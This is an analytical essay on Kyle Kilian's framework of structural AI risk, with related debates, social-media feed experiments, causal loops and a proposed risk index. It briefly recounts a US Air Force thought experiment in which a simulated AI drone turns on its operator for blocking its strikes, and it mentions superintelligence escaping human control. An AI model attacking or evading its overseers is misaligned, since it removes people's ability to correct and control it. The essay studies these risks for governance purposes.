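# Kyle Kilian's framework of structural risk from AI

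## Accidents, misuse and structure: the debate Kilian entered

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) refers to harm that arises from the conditions in which people build and use AI, such as commercial competition, rivalry between states, or the collapse of trust in public information. The term comes from AI governance, the field that studies how societies might steer the technology. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kyle Kilian tries to turn it into a framework. He defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events that feed back on one another, incentives, and imbalances of power. On this view, a system failure or an attack is usually the last link in a chain. Kilian sorts the earlier links into antecedent structural causes, antecedent AI system causes, and deleterious feedback loops.

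Much of this was under discussion before Kilian wrote, starting from a simpler division. In the late 2010s, most people who worked on AI policy divided the dangers into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is the chance that an AI system does harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, and the stock example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. Misuse risk is the chance that people use an AI system to do harm, such as by faking a video of a politician or fitting a small drone with explosives and target recognition. Engineers who worried about accidents tried to make systems interpretable, so that a person can follow what the algorithm is doing, and robust, so that an unfamiliar situation does not lead to catastrophic failure. People who worried about misuse talked about reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful tools from people who would use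 them to do harm.

### Two questions about structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found the division into accidents and misuse too narrow. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They argued that both categories focus on the last step of a causal chain, where a person misused the system or the system misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through measures such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for offenders. Both categories also assume that the harm would have been much less likely if one agent had behaved differently, whether that agent was a malicious person whose motives or access ought to change or an engineer who ought to be more patient or more competent. Zwetsloot and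 Dafoe think this assumption is wrong in many situations, because the pressures would have stayed the same.

They compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. The slope stands for structure, meaning the incentives, institutions and relations of power and trust within which people and organisations act.

The First World War shows why dividing risks into accidents and misuse could miss something large. On one prominent reading, the interlocking timetables of European railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to cause and widen a war that few had wanted for its own sake. On this reading, the railways ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit.

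The structural perspective therefore adds two questions to the existing ones: how does AI affect structure, and how does structure affect AI?

Nuclear deterrence is the main example of AI affecting structure. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a first attack, so each must keep its missiles, submarines and command systems out of the enemy's reach. AI that analyses large amounts of sensor data could help a state find and track these forces. A rival that fears losing them then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI could therefore make a war more likely even if the war itself involved no AI. Better engineering might not remove the danger, because the pressure to escalate comes from fear, which could arise even if the tracking technology works poorly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. They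 see the same mechanism in less dramatic cases. AI may favour attackers over defenders in cyber operations, or large firms over small ones, and it may make personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate how structure affects AI with a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, where an accident perspective would lead one to look. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

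This case is less clear than the nuclear one by the paper's own test. A single engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might well have prevented this death, and some of the pressure came from one identifiable executive. So the crash does not show that changing one agent would have made no difference. It supports the weaker but still useful claim that better detection alone would not have saved the victim, and that preventing another such crash requires asking why competent engineers thought the trade was worth making.

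The two questions also lead to different remedies. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on companies through regulation and liability, provided the regulators have enough money and competence. Competing countries have no such authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed. An official can fully understand the accident risk and still feel unable to avoid it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists in AI policy, and work on shared norms and institutions to start early. Their precedents were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the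 ozone layer.

### A perspective or a category?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed a way of looking at risks, but they could easily be read as proposing a third kind of risk, and some writers read them that way. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for instance, lists accident, misuse and structural risks together as risks that organisations need to manage, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the third.

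Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, wrote the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) with Jess Whittlestone because they had noticed their own confusion about the boundaries of "structural risk". They argued that structure is primarily a perspective. Taking it means asking how incentives make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do things that end in harm. This question applies to any risk, including those that everyone would call accidents or misuse.

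Any risk can be viewed from a structural perspective, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much of a budget should go to "structural risk". Clarke and Whittlestone suggest replacing these with answerable questions about how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other interventions. They allow that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but that person should state the definition and accept that its boundary is vague.

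They still thought it worth distinguishing two groups of risks, which match the two questions of 2019. One group, AI risks with structural causes, includes the Uber crash, which they also describe as partly an accident. It also includes a case that is partly misuse, in which researchers release a language model because publication brings them reputation, and other people then use it to spread misinformation. Finally, it includes some stories in which companies and armies hand more and more control to AI systems because those that refuse cannot compete. Nobody in these stories need be malicious or incompetent, so they are neither accidents nor misuse as Clarke and Whittlestone use the terms.

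The other group is "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, where the last event before the harm need not involve AI. The nuclear example belongs here, as does a case where easily produced misinformation has made people distrust what they read, and a government then cannot organise a response to an unrelated crisis. AI might also speed up advances in biotechnology, which might then reach someone who wants to do damage. That case involves malice, but a more monopolistic market or a gradual loss of privacy need not. Both groups therefore cut across the distinction between accident and misuse, as the authors intended. Causation can also run in both directions, as when AI intensifies a rivalry and the rivalry then speeds up the development of AI. Kilian later gave such cycles their own category.

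Clarke later lost enthusiasm for the scheme, writing in a reply under the post that it now seemed mostly to introduce unnecessary abstraction. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each case by whichever cause is mostly responsible, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean. This is a serious worry for anyone building a classification on this scheme, because when several causes jointly produce an event, as in the Uber crash, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

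### Who is to blame for an accident?

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objected to the distinction between accidents and misuse for a different reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, published on 30 January 2023, he asked people to stop drawing it without caveats (Krueger, 2023). He thought that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably final disaster, was structural, as with climate change.

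Krueger argues that without regulation, people who develop a technology with large side effects on others, such as AI, will tend to deploy it recklessly. If disaster follows, he thinks neither "misuse" nor "accident" is the right word for it. "Misuse" suggests villains who got precisely what they wanted, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are only somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. "Accident" makes the result sound unpredictable, which excuses developers who should have known better and in some cases did.

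Krueger recommended the Clarke and Whittlestone post as a good primer, which is a little odd, since the claim about a large majority is just the kind they had said makes no sense. Following their method, one can read the claim to mean that bad incentives play an important part in most of the likely routes to catastrophe. That version makes sense, and one could argue for it route by route. Krueger's post begins that argument with a general expectation about how companies behave, but most of the argument is still missing.

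The replies mainly concerned the word "accident". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that Krueger had the connotations backwards. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounds much more like an excuse, because it suggests that the fault lies in the structure and that no particular person or company did wrong. Shah did agree that outside the deployment of a technology or product, "accident" suggests that nobody is to blame. Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical case against the structural framing, but still thought it was often the better description. The remaining practical worry was that people may conclude that developers simply need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

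Others in the thread agreed with Shah about how the word "accident" is used. John Wentworth said that industrial accidents usually come from painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the US presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep some word to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. In Byrnes's experience, newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI concern the second scenario.

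The critics seem right about usage. If "accident risk" means only that a system behaves in ways nobody intended, the term doesn't imply anything about fault, and a grossly negligent accident is still an accident. But Krueger's objection to the dichotomy, which he later said was his main point, still stands. Sorting disasters into accidents and misuse by intention leaves no obvious place for harm that someone foresaw, did not want, and risked anyway. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post offers a finer scale from law, running from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. The Uber engineers would fall somewhere in the middle of that scale, going by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the crash.

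Shah's remark about excuses is also still relevant, because people who call a risk "structural" can disagree about who is to blame. Krueger describes a structure in which many people ought to have known better. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) locates the danger in AI organisations that drift towards failure without negligence or malice, and that can complete every safety process while they drift. On that account, telling developers to take more care will achieve little, whereas Krueger's account implies that some of them could have acted differently and that it is important to say so.

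Kilian drew on both sides of this debate without fully choosing between them. He calls structural risks a distinct category in the introduction to the May 2025 text, but later writes, citing Clarke, that they are clearer as a perspective. He also cites Krueger and Clarke together for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural. Krueger held something close to that view, at least about existential risk, but Clarke and Whittlestone had argued against framing the matter that way.

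### Kilian and the paper

Kilian came to the subject from national security. RAND, the American research organisation where Kilian is now a senior technical analyst, records 15 years in the US Defense Department and intelligence community, including deployments as an intelligence analyst supporting special operations. Kilian's Foresight Institute page lists two posts before RAND: research lead at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, and deputy director of the Transformative Futures Institute, which Kilian gives as an affiliation on the paper. In 2022 Kilian and Mark Bailey, identified in a later column, *Beyond the Sandbox*, as a department chair at the National Intelligence University, had already urged readers of HSToday (Homeland Security Today) to look "beyond accidents and misuse". They used the phrase to draw attention to AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives, and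 listed structural risk separately.

Kilian posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 21 June 2024 and revised it on 16 August 2024 and 16 May 2025. The categories stayed almost the same, but the abstract changed. In the first version, Kilian addressed policymakers and national security officials and promised to map, simulate and "game" the dynamics, while the last version is about foresight and adaptive governance. The journal *AI & Society* then published the paper. The usual publication date, 29 July 2025, comes from a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, rather than the publisher. The date should be treated with some caution because the same summary gives the share of AI risks with structural underpinnings as 75%, where Kilian had written only "most".

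## Kilian's three categories of structural risk

Kilian opens the May 2025 text with a story that a US Air Force colonel told at a conference in May 2023. The colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone, trained to attack missile sites, turned on its own operator because the operator kept blocking its strikes. Journalists reported it widely, and the next day the Air Force explained that it was only a thought experiment. Kilian thinks failures and attacks like this get most of the public's attention because they are vivid and easy to grasp. He wants to study the pressures that might lead an air force to field such a drone too early, which are harder to picture.

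Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Kilian treats accidents and misuse as proximate causes, the last links in a chain. Earlier conditions affect how likely these events are and how much damage they do. The conditions and the technology also change each other. For example, a company that releases a powerful system too early makes a failure more likely. The release may also give attackers better cyber tools, which raises tension between states and gives each a reason to hurry. He concludes that analysts and policymakers have to work on these interactions as well as the final event.

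That conclusion needs another premise, which Kilian doesn't supply, because a condition can contribute to a harm even if changing it isn't the best way to prevent that harm. For example, a locked laboratory door may stop a theft whatever the thief's incentives were.

Kilian defines structural risk as dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within society. This definition is very broad. It does not mention harm, so read literally it would cover healthy price competition between two chatbot companies. His examples show that he means harmful dynamics.

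Kilian's historical parallel is fossil fuel. Coal and railways led to factories, pollution and larger cities, and eventually to the engines that carried armies to the front in the Second World War. This shows that a technology can have remote effects, but almost everything in the twentieth century can be traced partly to coal, and no official in 1830 could have done much with that information. Submarine warfare is a better example because it has an identifiable turning point. Kilian writes that all sides considered unrestricted attacks on shipping unthinkable until Germany began them in the First World War, after which they all adopted the tactic.

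### Antecedent structural causes

An antecedent structural cause is a social, economic or political condition that comes before an AI hazard and makes it more likely or worse. Kilian's main example is the norm of open release. Programmers have long published their code so that others can use and improve it, and some AI developers do the same with their models, publishing both the code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the practice by arguing that controlling who gets a model concentrates power in a few hands.

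Kilian takes that concern seriously but sees two dangers. Users can remove a model's safety training with a little further training, so an open release also helps people who want to do harm. And a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release cannot recall the copies. A government that had already built the model into its defence systems would depend on the developer's safety standards, as would everyone whose networks connect to those systems.

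The norm of openness is a good example of a structural cause because it leads to both misuse and accidents, and the people who follow it mean well. It also shows how hard structural causes can be to fix. Kilian proposes degrees of openness, with the tightest limits on the most capable general-purpose models. But limits on release leave more power with the companies that hold the models, and he counts imbalances of power as a structural risk too. He doesn't say how to weigh the risks of openness against those of concentrated power.

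The other main example is the pressure to hand decisions to AI. Businesses and governments save labour by giving AI systems work that people used to do, and each time they give up a little control. Kilian worries that the systems will steer everyone towards whatever option looks best or most probable, and that as their outputs feed into later decisions, people, organisations and states will consider fewer and fewer options.

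He supports this by claiming that AI systems are "inherently deterministic", whereas human choices contain some randomness. He explains in a footnote that even the random elements in neural networks come from pseudo-random number generators, which always produce the same sequence from the same starting value. However, a user who asks a chatbot the same question twice may still get different answers, because the starting value has changed.

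The worry about uniform decisions doesn't depend on AI systems being deterministic. The danger comes from many people relying on the same few systems, and from those systems favouring the same answers. If a hundred ministries consult a model that picks its answers at random but recommends the same policy 95% of the time, about 95 of them will get the same advice. A hundred fully deterministic systems trained on different data, however, might each recommend a different policy.

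### Antecedent AI system causes

In this category, an AI system or capability changes society in a way that makes a later harm more likely or worse. Kilian argues, for example, that language models lower the barriers to serious weapons. They are cheap, easy to use and good at many things, so people with little training could get help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. As evidence, he cites a drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to produce thousands of candidate chemical weapons in under six hours. Kilian dates this to 2023, but the news report he cites appeared in March 2022. More importantly, the system was a specialist tool, not a general language model. The case shows how easily someone can turn a useful system to a harmful purpose, but it is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do, and turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still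 take much more work.

Kilian mostly follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument on nuclear deterrence, which is that AI could make hidden missiles and submarines easier to find. He adds that states may lose trust if they merely suspect a rival of putting autonomous functions into its strategic weapons. His example is Russia's apparent leak of plans for Status-6, an undersea drone able to carry a thermonuclear warhead.

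#### Social media feeds

Kilian's most developed example is the algorithm that chooses what people see on social media. He writes that many people believe such algorithms at least partly drive political polarisation, and that they gradually shift people's preferences, usually towards more extreme content, because this makes people easier to predict. A few sentences later, he states as fact that this process has increased far-right extremism and incited violence in Ethiopia and Myanmar.

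Wide belief in the claim about polarisation is weak evidence for it, but researchers have tested it directly in the United States. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 election. On Facebook, uncivil content in these users' feeds fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. But the users became no less polarised on political issues or in their feelings towards the other party. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and also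 found no measurable effect on attitudes.

These results are less decisive than they look. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment, so the comparison group was not seeing the usual feed. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% in this period. This criticism applies most directly to the results on misinformation, but it could affect the others too. Experiments on individual readers also cannot capture how the algorithm changes what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the possibility that if the algorithm rewards divisive posts, people will write more of them, and everyone will then see them, whichever feed they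 use.

A later experiment suggests another reason for the null result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for the others had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. So Guess and colleagues may have found no effect because they only switched algorithms off, after the algorithms had already shaped people's habits. The comparison is imperfect because only 24% of participants had been using the chronological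 feed, and they may differ from the rest. Neither switch changed affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for Kilian's view. The journal *Science* published it in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, with altered feeds for the last seven days. The preprint reports feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to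 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed by 2.11 degrees compared with a control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them cooled by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79).

Piccardi and colleagues compare each change, measured after a week's treatment, to about three years of the long-run trend in American partisan hostility. But the intervals nearly reach zero, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The control groups also kept X's normal algorithm, so the study can't show whether that algorithm is worse than a chronological feed. Kilian's account is most convincing if hostile posts spread because they hold people's attention. In this study, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

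Two other studies offer some support. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closest to testing the loop itself. In its controlled experiment, personalised rankings combined with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarised. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems in a field experiment with 9,386 users and reported a statistically significant effect on polarisation.

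The evidence supports a weaker version of Kilian's example. The way feeds rank posts can change political opinions, and hostile posts can make people more hostile, but the two direct tests of ordinary feed algorithms found no effect on hostility between supporters of different parties. None of these experiments covered Ethiopia or Myanmar, or followed people for years.

### Deleterious feedback loops

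In a deleterious feedback loop, an effect strengthens its own cause. Kilian's clearest example is the race to build AI. Companies release systems sooner, and may cut corners on safety, because they fear falling behind. Governments with the same fear fund AI, which intensifies the competition between companies. The resulting systems may shift the balance between attack and defence, which gives other governments a reason to spend more. Governments in a hurry also buy from the few leading companies, and so come to depend on them.

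Kilian describes another loop involving computer chips. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the army, increased American distrust. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, which created a black market and pushed China to develop its own chip industry. Kilian attributes the restrictions to the CHIPS Act, but that law mainly subsidises chip-making in the United States. The restrictions came from export rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has expanded in several rounds since 2022, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) recounts.

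For this to be a loop, China's response has to bring about further American restrictions, and Kilian doesn't show that it did. American policy also loosened in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. In May the bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply companies with headquarters in China, even at sites abroad, but that requirement dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

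The cycle Kilian describes is possible, but the January change shows that governments can also step back from it. An account of the rivalry therefore has to include what slows it down.

Kilian's last loop concerns intelligence analysis. Agencies collect far more material than their analysts can read, so they have a strong reason to let AI sort it. The AI would then influence what analysts look at, and their conclusions could be fed back into it, so that they consider fewer hypotheses each time. Analysts might defer to outputs whose sources they cannot check, and journalists and legislators often lack the access or expertise to catch the mistakes. Kilian presents this as a forecast and cites no agency where it has happened.

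*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a similar mechanism in more detail. Toby Pilditch, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute who commented on drafts of Kilian's paper, starts from three premises. The first is that people reason badly about uncertain futures, especially on large problems with unclear goals and disputed facts. The second is that powerful organisations increasingly want language models to help. The third is that little evidence shows the models are good at this kind of reasoning, partly because the number of possible choices and explanations grows very quickly with the size of the problem, and partly because some uncertainties cannot be resolved.

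People most want help from AI with the problems where they are least able to spot a bad answer. Mistakes go unnoticed, so trust grows and oversight weakens. Other organisations see the tools in use and adopt them, people lose practice at reasoning for themselves, and decisions become more alike. Because the problems are connected, one error can also lead to bad decisions elsewhere.

Pilditch's premise about the models describes those of 2024 and needs retesting as they improve. Pilditch expected that they could come to reason better than people, in which case the same rapid uptake would do good. Users therefore need to know how well the models perform on the problems they actually face. This is hardest to find out in the cases that worry Pilditch, where the right answer may stay unclear for years.

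### Where the categories overlap

Kilian says his approach is similar to the one in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Antecedent structural causes match Clarke's "AI risks with structural causes". Antecedent AI system causes roughly match Clarke's "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", but Kilian's category is broader because it also includes someone using an AI system to design a biological weapon, which most people would call misuse.

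Feedback loops are Kilian's addition, and they are useful to consider. A single cause may do its damage once, but a loop can keep growing until something stops it, and weakening any one link slows the whole cycle. However, Kilian also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so risks differ only in how much feedback they involve, and feedback can't separate one group of risks from another.

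Kilian's examples overlap across the categories. Racing is a structural cause when a company releases an unsafe model under competitive pressure, and it is also the main example of a feedback loop. Kilian lists the narrowing of human choice as a structural cause, although an AI system does the narrowing and he describes it as a feedback process. He uses it again under feedback loops, as the problem with intelligence analysis. He concedes that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others.

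So the scheme fails as a rule for sorting risks, but it is still useful for asking what pressures led people to build or release a system, what the system changed, and whether that change added to the original pressures. With open release, the original pressure might be a norm among programmers, the change might be that more people can run a powerful model, and the added pressure might be that rivals feel they must publish too. The feed experiments show that one of these links can easily hold while another remains in doubt, so each answer needs its own evidence.

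Kilian also ranks structural risk above other risks, writing that the interaction of technology and society poses "a more pressing and near-term challenge to international security" than accidents and bad actors do. He gives no estimates of likelihood or damage for either. The comparison also seems hard to make, because on his own account structural forces do much of their harm by causing accidents and misuse. If a race leads a company to release a faulty system and the system fails, the harm counts as both structural and accidental. Kilian says elsewhere that structural risk is clearer as a perspective, and a perspective can't be more pressing than the events it helps to explain. A testable claim would compare two remedies for the same danger, for example that easing the pressure to release a model early would prevent more failures than spending the same effort on testing it.

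## Trust, power and incentives: from causes to measurement and policy

Comparing two remedies in this way requires knowing which forces push people towards a dangerous choice, and how strongly. Kilian calls these forces drivers and names three: trust, power and incentives. Each includes its opposite, so distrust and loss of control count too. The drivers also affect one another. In the race between states, for instance, distrust gives each side an incentive to arm.

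These headings are broad enough to cover most of politics, but it is useful to separate trust from incentives because they can call for different remedies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a "trust dilemma". Superintelligence might start a war or escape human control, so each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country believes about the other. Better ways of checking on a rival could therefore end a race of this kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust would not help and the race would continue until someone changed the payoffs.

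Kilian also places the drivers at different levels, from individuals and companies up to states and the world, to find where a policy would have the most effect. One of his chains, with his labels in parentheses, begins with a state that doesn't trust an adversary to show restraint with AI (trust, state level). The state then rushes untested AI into its strategic defences (incentives and power, state level). This could upset the balance between attack and defence and even lead to a global conflict (power, global level).

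Some of Kilian's labels are harder to follow. He classifies a company skipping safety standards because of market pressure as a trust problem, although market pressure is an incentive. This matters if the labels are supposed to guide policy, because a lack of trust might call for independent inspection, while a bad incentive might call for heavier fines.

### Causal loops

Kilian uses a causal loop diagram to show how the drivers interact. Arrows marked plus or minus connect the variables. A plus usually means that two variables move in the same direction, and a minus that they move in opposite directions. With a thermostat, for example, more heating raises the temperature (plus), and a higher temperature reduces the heating (minus), so the temperature stabilizes. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), which applies systems thinking to AI governance, uses the standard names for the two kinds of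 loop. A balancing loop restores stability, as the thermostat does, and a reinforcing loop amplifies the original change.

A loop with an even number of minus links is reinforcing. Each minus link reverses the direction of a change, so pairs of them cancel out, and a rise in any variable leads to a further rise in that variable. With an odd number, one reversal is left over, so the rise leads to a fall and the loop is balancing.

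Kilian's diagram has two labelled loops, both reinforcing. One concerns the information ecosystem and the other concerns imbalances of power. The information loop has three links:

- More disinformation lowers people's trust in what they read (minus).
- Lower trust prompts states to put out AI-made counter-messaging (minus, because one falls as the other rises).
- More counter-messaging adds to the disinformation (plus).

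The loop is reinforcing because it has two minus links, but this depends on the last link, from government messaging to disinformation, being a plus. If a government's messages were accurate and people believed them, more messaging would mean less disinformation. The last link would then be a minus, and with three minus links the loop would be balancing. Kilian assumes that governments would overreact. That may well be right, but this claim about how governments behave needs evidence from actual campaigns.

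Kilian's account of cyber defence contains a loop with no minus links, so it reinforces itself. Damaging intrusions lead governments to automate the defence of their networks. More AI in more connected systems creates more places for failures and attacks, and further intrusions strengthen the case for automation. Kilian calls the process a virtuous circle in good times and a vicious one in a crisis. Whether it is virtuous again depends on the sign of one link, which is set by whether automated defences stop more attacks than they let in.

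Even with the right signs, the diagram doesn't show how strong the links are, so the same arrows and signs can describe a loop that dies out or one that keeps growing. Suppose an event adds 10 units of disinformation, and half of each addition comes back after a trip round the loop. The additions are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they total 20, so the loop doubles the damage before dying out. If each addition instead comes back at 1.1 times its size, the sequence is 10, 11, 12.1 and so on. The seventh return is almost twice the original shock, and the additions keep growing until something outside the loop stops them.

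These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how policy could stop a loop from growing. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so weakening any one link by a fifth would reduce 1.1 to 0.88. The shock would then die out after totalling about 83. A modest policy could therefore make a much larger difference to a loop that is only just growing than to one that is already fading. Time also matters, because a government has many more chances to respond to a loop that takes ten years to go round than to one that takes a week.

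Very few of these strengths are known. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on hostile posts estimated one link over one week, but measuring a full loop requires an estimate for every link. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, describes a similar loop between misinformation and gaps in governance, and says such risks remain difficult to quantify.

### The structural risk index

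Kilian thinks rough measures of structural risk are better than none, though he accepts that measuring it may seem implausible. He proposes a structural risk index with four dimensions, each with two variables. It is modelled on the political risk indices that governments and companies use to judge how stable a country is.

| Dimension | Variables | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Acceleration, propagation | How fast AI advances, and how widely it spreads |
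| Integration | Commercial, defence | How far businesses and armed forces adopt it |
| Policy | Increase, decrease | Progress on good policy, and refusal or retreat |
| Dependence | Individual, organisational | How much people and employers rely on it |

Much of the data already exists, for example at the OECD, the United Nations and Stanford University's AI Index. Other variables need judgement. To measure defence integration, Kilian suggests tracking press reports of military uses and data on procurement budgets, and having experts turn both into numbers. Each variable would be scored on a common scale, such as 1 to 10, and an analyst could then calculate a total for a state, an organisation or the world.

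However, Kilian gives no weights for the dimensions and calculates no scores. To see why this matters, suppose that two countries have the following invented risk scores, with the policy score reversed so that a high score means weak policy.

| | Diffusion | Integration | Policy | Dependence | Equal weights | Policy counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
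| Country B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.75 | 6.2 |

Country A is adopting AI quickly under strong rules, and country B is adopting it more slowly under weak ones. With equal weights, the index makes A look slightly riskier, but counting policy twice makes B look clearly riskier, even though neither country has changed. A government using the index to decide where to send help would therefore be relying on the choice of weights.

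Averaging also fits badly with the theory behind the index, because it counts each dimension separately, while Kilian argues that the danger comes from how the dimensions combine. A simple alternative is to multiply the four scores and take the fourth root. This gives A about 5.3 and B about 5.6, so B ranks as riskier even though the dimensions have equal weight. Anyone who builds the index should therefore publish the rankings under several methods and rely only on differences that hold under all of them.

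The choice of variables has two further problems. Kilian himself says that organisational dependence is quite similar to integration, so the total may count the same business adoption twice. Trust, one of his three drivers, also has no variable of its own, though he says later versions should measure trust between allies. For now, relations between two rivals could collapse without much change in either country's score.

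The loop diagram doesn't show how strongly one change causes another, and the index can't supply this information either, because it would measure how much AI a country has adopted. Scores collected over many years might help researchers estimate the strength of these effects, but scores from a single point in time would not.

### Simulations and wargames

Kilian proposes studying the interactions with agent-based simulation. A researcher creates many simulated actors, such as people, companies, criminals and states, and gives each a set of rules. For example, a simulated company might release its model early whenever a competitor gets ahead. The researcher runs the simulation hundreds or thousands of times with different rules or starting conditions and looks for unexpected patterns. Kilian suggests giving each actor values for trust, power and incentives, or using the index to set the starting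 conditions. He warns that too many actors and too much detail would make the results less useful.

The results would become scenarios that officials, companies or military planners would play through in wargames to see where their decisions matter. Kilian also wants language models to help, from suggesting drivers to running the games.

The main difficulty is that a simulation can only work out the consequences of its rules. If a researcher writes the rule that distrustful states always deploy untested AI, the simulation will produce an arms race, but that is not evidence that real states behave that way. Researchers would learn more by varying the rule to see how strongly states must react to distrust before the race escalates out of control. That would identify the links most worth measuring. It could also show whether a policy works across a wide range of assumptions or only under the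 ones its supporters prefer.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published scores for Kilian's index or a simulation built on it. In related work, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models as players in a game about regulating AI, and *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates the adoption of AI. Neither appears to be an attempt to carry out Kilian's plan.

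*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a different way to measure some of the same things. Analysts trace a path from a feature of an AI system, such as a dangerous capability, through technical or social steps to a harm, or work backwards from the harm. This is more useful than a national score for deciding what to fix, because it shows where an intervention could break the path. A national score would be better for noticing broad changes that nobody has yet connected to a particular harm.

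### Backstops, limits and pauses

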